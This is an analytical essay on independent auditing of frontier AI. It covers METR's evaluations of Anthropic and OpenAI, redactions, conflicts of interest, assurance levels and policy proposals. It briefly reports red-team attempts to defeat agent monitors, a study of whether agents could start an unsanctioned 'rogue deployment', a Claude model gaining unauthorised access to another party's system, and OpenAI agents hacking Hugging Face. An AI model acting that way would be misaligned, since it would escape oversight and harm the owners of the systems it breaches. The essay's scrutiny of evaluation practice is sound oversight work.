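What buyers ask for also matters. A purchasing officer who must show that a supplier's AI is well governed will look for a document that is easy to name and check, which is currently an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Such requests could make this management-system certificate standard without increasing demand for people who can test whether a hiring tool or a medical chatbot works.

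Insurers have a better reason to care whether an audit is thorough, because they pay when the system fails. Suppose an insurer covers a company for £5 million of losses from its AI, and a thorough audit would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. The audit saves the insurer an expected £50,000 a year, so it can offer clients who have one a discount of up to that amount. It has no reason to reward a superficial audit. This is roughly how Underwriters Laboratories grew. But the insurer has to know that the audit reduces claims, and there are few past claims to learn from. Until there are more, insurers may also fall back on whichever certificate is easiest to recognise.

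Regulators could ask for particular credentials in their own sectors, and some might choose well. But *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain. The financial regulator could therefore recognise one certificate and the medicines regulator another, which would add to the confusion.

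ISACA seems to expect more from the law than from voluntary demand. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* (Shepherd, 2026), its chief executive, Erik Prusch, described the coming work of AI compliance as "Sarbanes-Oxley on steroids". Prusch has a commercial interest in this prediction because ISACA sells certificates, but the comparison is apt, since Sarbanes-Oxley created work for auditors because companies had to comply with it.

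The British government could get some of the same effect by paying for one specific task. For example, it could require a registered assurer from outside the supplier to test an AI system and sign the report before a department uses the system to help decide benefit claims. This rule would favour people who can examine the system itself and give them a reason to register. The roadmap's actions do not include a purchasing rule.

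## The groups that already examine frontier AI models

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. No law requires these companies to give METR access, and no licence exists for the work. In Abbott's terms, METR has a workplace claim, as accountants had before 1933, because developers keep asking it to do the job.

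### What METR does

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside another research group and became independent in 2023. It tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to METR's list of publications. It also investigates accidents and looks for weaknesses in developers' safeguards by attacking them. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In October METR published a report on a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

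METR's widest project so far was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

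The companies could not veto the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, so readers of the report on four companies could not tell whether a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left. Companies could also remove their own non-public information from the public report, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

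METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. These compromises are small, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but an auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to make them.

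Evaluators with access must also protect what the developer shares. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see. In a separate security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A small testing group has to pay for this protection before it can ask for deep access, and a developer that shares material with ten evaluators could lose it through the least careful one.

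### Reading what the public cannot

Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full text and commented on each of the five redactions. Readers could therefore get an outsider's opinion on whether the missing passages mattered. State officials in Illinois will not necessarily have such an opinion.

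METR does not always agree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that people answer such surveys unreliably. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up by about 20 per cent, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

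Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made eight claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One was that a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone noticing. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the overall risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

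METR's staff next worked inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

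In its public report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it was also consistent with 1.3.

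In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

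METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning about the speed-up. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to state that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

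| | What METR could see | What the company could do to METR's text | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and private information at four companies | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw | Some supporting detail |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Staff and internal data over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information | Most of the best evidence |

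Anthropic had the most control over the October review but did not use it, probably because METR had seen only what Anthropic had already chosen to write down. The deeper access produced more important findings and also gave Anthropic more to redact. Its reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing what speeds up research would help rivals copy it. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

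Giving an outside evaluator access can also help before the evaluator has read anything. In August, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts of model activity to share with METR when they found a set that their own scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The set contained an incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to someone else's real system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

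### Free computing and shared offices

METR took no payment for the acceleration assessment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models. METR relies on outside funders and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore does not face the pressure that auditors in Gujarat faced because the factories they examined paid their fees.

Free computing can still be worth a lot. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. The credits equal less than 1 per cent of METR's new commitments, so METR could have bought them itself. The choice of model is harder to fix. A related model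 might overlook the same things as the one involved in the attack, but using a rival's model would mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' rules, because an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have a conflict of interest.

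Embedded evaluators seem to lack the authority of bank supervisors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the two, but a bank cannot make its supervisor leave. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic needs qualifying, because METR has published several findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed. Its staff could still be unintentionally lenient, and assigning someone else to the job reduces that risk more than disclosing a friendship does.

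In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it for money or operations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access like that of its own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance. This is better than the right to remove anything non-public, but Anthropic decides what falls into each category, and no outsider can overrule a broad reading.

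### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn much of what they know by talking to its staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

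The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders have not seen what the researchers sent, so they cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a real breach to deal with, since permission to talk to an evaluator does not cover sharing every document. Either way, other employees who receive a question from METR now have to wonder whether a full answer could get them fired, and the evaluator will not know what they left out. A contract between developer and evaluator could reduce this fear by listing what staff may discuss and through which channel.

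### Four levels of assurance

METR's October and November findings have the same name but rest on very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for every audit to state how much confidence it justifies. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word. Similarly, in accounting, a full audit gives "reasonable" assurance, and a review with less checking gives "limited" assurance.

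| Level | What the auditor does | Can anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly examines particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on company statements and looks at risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
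| AAL-4 | Does enough to rule out any materially significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards always run when staff use a powerful model. An AAL-1 auditor might test the safeguards on one system and accept the company's description of the others. At AAL-2, the auditor would inspect internal records and interview engineers to see whether some teams bypass the safeguards. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to detect a hidden copy of the model running without the safeguards. Poly Implant Prothèse could hide its industrial silicone because TÜV Rheinland worked at roughly the lowest level.

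METR's October review was near the bottom of this scale because it relied on Anthropic's own document. The November assessment had access closer to AAL-2 but covered only one question.

Brundage and colleagues borrow other parts of the scheme from financial audit, including the word "material", which accountants use for an error big enough to change a reader's decision. Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and a shorter version to the public. The company could correct factual mistakes before publication but not change the conclusions. Auditors would earn tiered credentials with endorsements for specialisms, and firms that lacked a skill could subcontract or form a consortium.

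They depart from accountancy on how long a finding should last. An audit of last year's accounts stays true of last year, but a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days. They want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse when an assumption fails. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards in March and the developer rewrote them in April, the approval would end in April. They also want audits to cover more than the Illinois Act does, including security, unintended behaviour, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

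A level describes how hard the auditor looked for false statements. It does not guarantee that the tests measured the right thing. A team with excellent access could still use a poor test of biological risk.

### Is there anything to verify yet?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that auditing should come first. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to act more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing the evidence, so that readers need to trust their honesty but not their judgement. This would also let outsiders spot incompetent or overly friendly evaluators.

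Brundage and colleagues answer in part that transparency alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The November assessment supports both sides. METR was investigating an open question, as Cotra recommends, but confidentiality kept most of its best evidence from readers. For now, an auditor can verify whether a developer ran a promised test, but estimating the chance that the developer's next model will escape control still requires research.

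### Three proposals for paying and choosing evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors to audits. Neutral assignment and shared funding were two of the changes in the Gujarat trial. New auditing firms would gain most, because they could get work without knowing anyone at a developer. METR would lose some of the advantage its relationships give it.

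The weak point is that the industry fee would be opt-in. Developers that expected a good result would have the most reason to join, and the others could keep choosing their own examiners. A state could close this gap by accepting only assigned audits. The federation proposal also raises the concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. The proposed clearinghouse would be exposed to it too, as the PCAOB has been.

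Anthropic's framework of June 2026 keeps the developer and evaluator in direct contact but gives the developer less control. The evaluator would publish a review that includes its opinion on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The evaluator would have to keep details such as a model's architecture, size and cost secret, but could otherwise publish its concerns, according to the California Assembly committee's July analysis. The government would write standards for evaluators, help new ones start, provide public or pooled money, and explore licences.

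Established evaluators would benefit from the money, and the first licence requirements would probably describe people like them. Anthropic would benefit because its rivals would have to accept scrutiny that it already accepts voluntarily. It may also want state laws overridden in exchange. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden much state law, and doubts that it was clearly better than no bill. Anthropic has promised a fuller proposal on funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026.

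*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a paper by Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, concentrates on what evaluators could share, including a code of conduct, standards of practice, accreditation, clear rules on liability, common test criteria and software tools. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" the evaluator works out with the client what a good result would be. Common criteria are needed because two firms that do this separately cannot compare their results.

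Fathom's plan makes smaller changes to how examiners are paid than the other two plans do. Patrick Sullivan, of the audit firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that a paid examiner will never look fully impartial, and he wants accreditors to oversee the audit firms and enforce the rules. European governments supervised TÜV Rheinland in roughly this way, with little success in the PIP case. Fathom's interviewees sell evaluations and would gain from the accreditation and specialist insurance they ask for. Their clients, who now often choose an evaluator by reputation, would also gain.

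### The European code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits the developers that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own, to examine the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

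The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to help train more of them. The code requires evaluators to know the risk in question, have experience testing models and protect confidential information. It does not license evaluators or assign them to developers, so each developer chooses its own. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against good-faith testing or publication. These duties go further than anything in the Illinois Act, but the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

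The European Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model. Stan reports that in June 2026 Europe appointed 60 independent experts who can advise the Commission's AI Office and warn it of risks. METR also gives the AI Office technical help, while relying on access from the companies the office regulates.

### Skills that accountants and certifiers lack

Anthropic's February survey shows how these groups' work differs. An accountant would check that the survey took place, that the totals matched the answers and that Anthropic reported them fairly. An ISO/IEC 42001 assessor would check that the company had a risk assessment process and followed it. METR's staff asked whether such a survey could support Anthropic's conclusion, a question that required knowledge of statistics and of how AI researchers work.

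Testers also need to be able to get a model to do its best and notice if it behaves differently because it recognises a test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators may also have to test the software around a model, because better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. An accounting firm could hire people with these skills, but its partners would have trouble judging their work.

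Evaluators lack some habits that auditors learn early. Fathom describes auditors as trained in evidence, professional scepticism and standing behind a written opinion. METR publishes its reviews under its own name or its authors' names, but no board could strike anyone off for a careless review, and no inspector checks its files. Accountants also have rules about ties to friends and former employers, while METR has so far relied partly on disclosing such ties to readers.

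Anthropic already combines these skills itself by using METR, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. This arrangement fits Abbott's idea of divided labour, except that the company under examination assigns the work. Accenture also formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. If that gave Accenture a financial interest in Anthropic, the Illinois Act would probably disqualify it.
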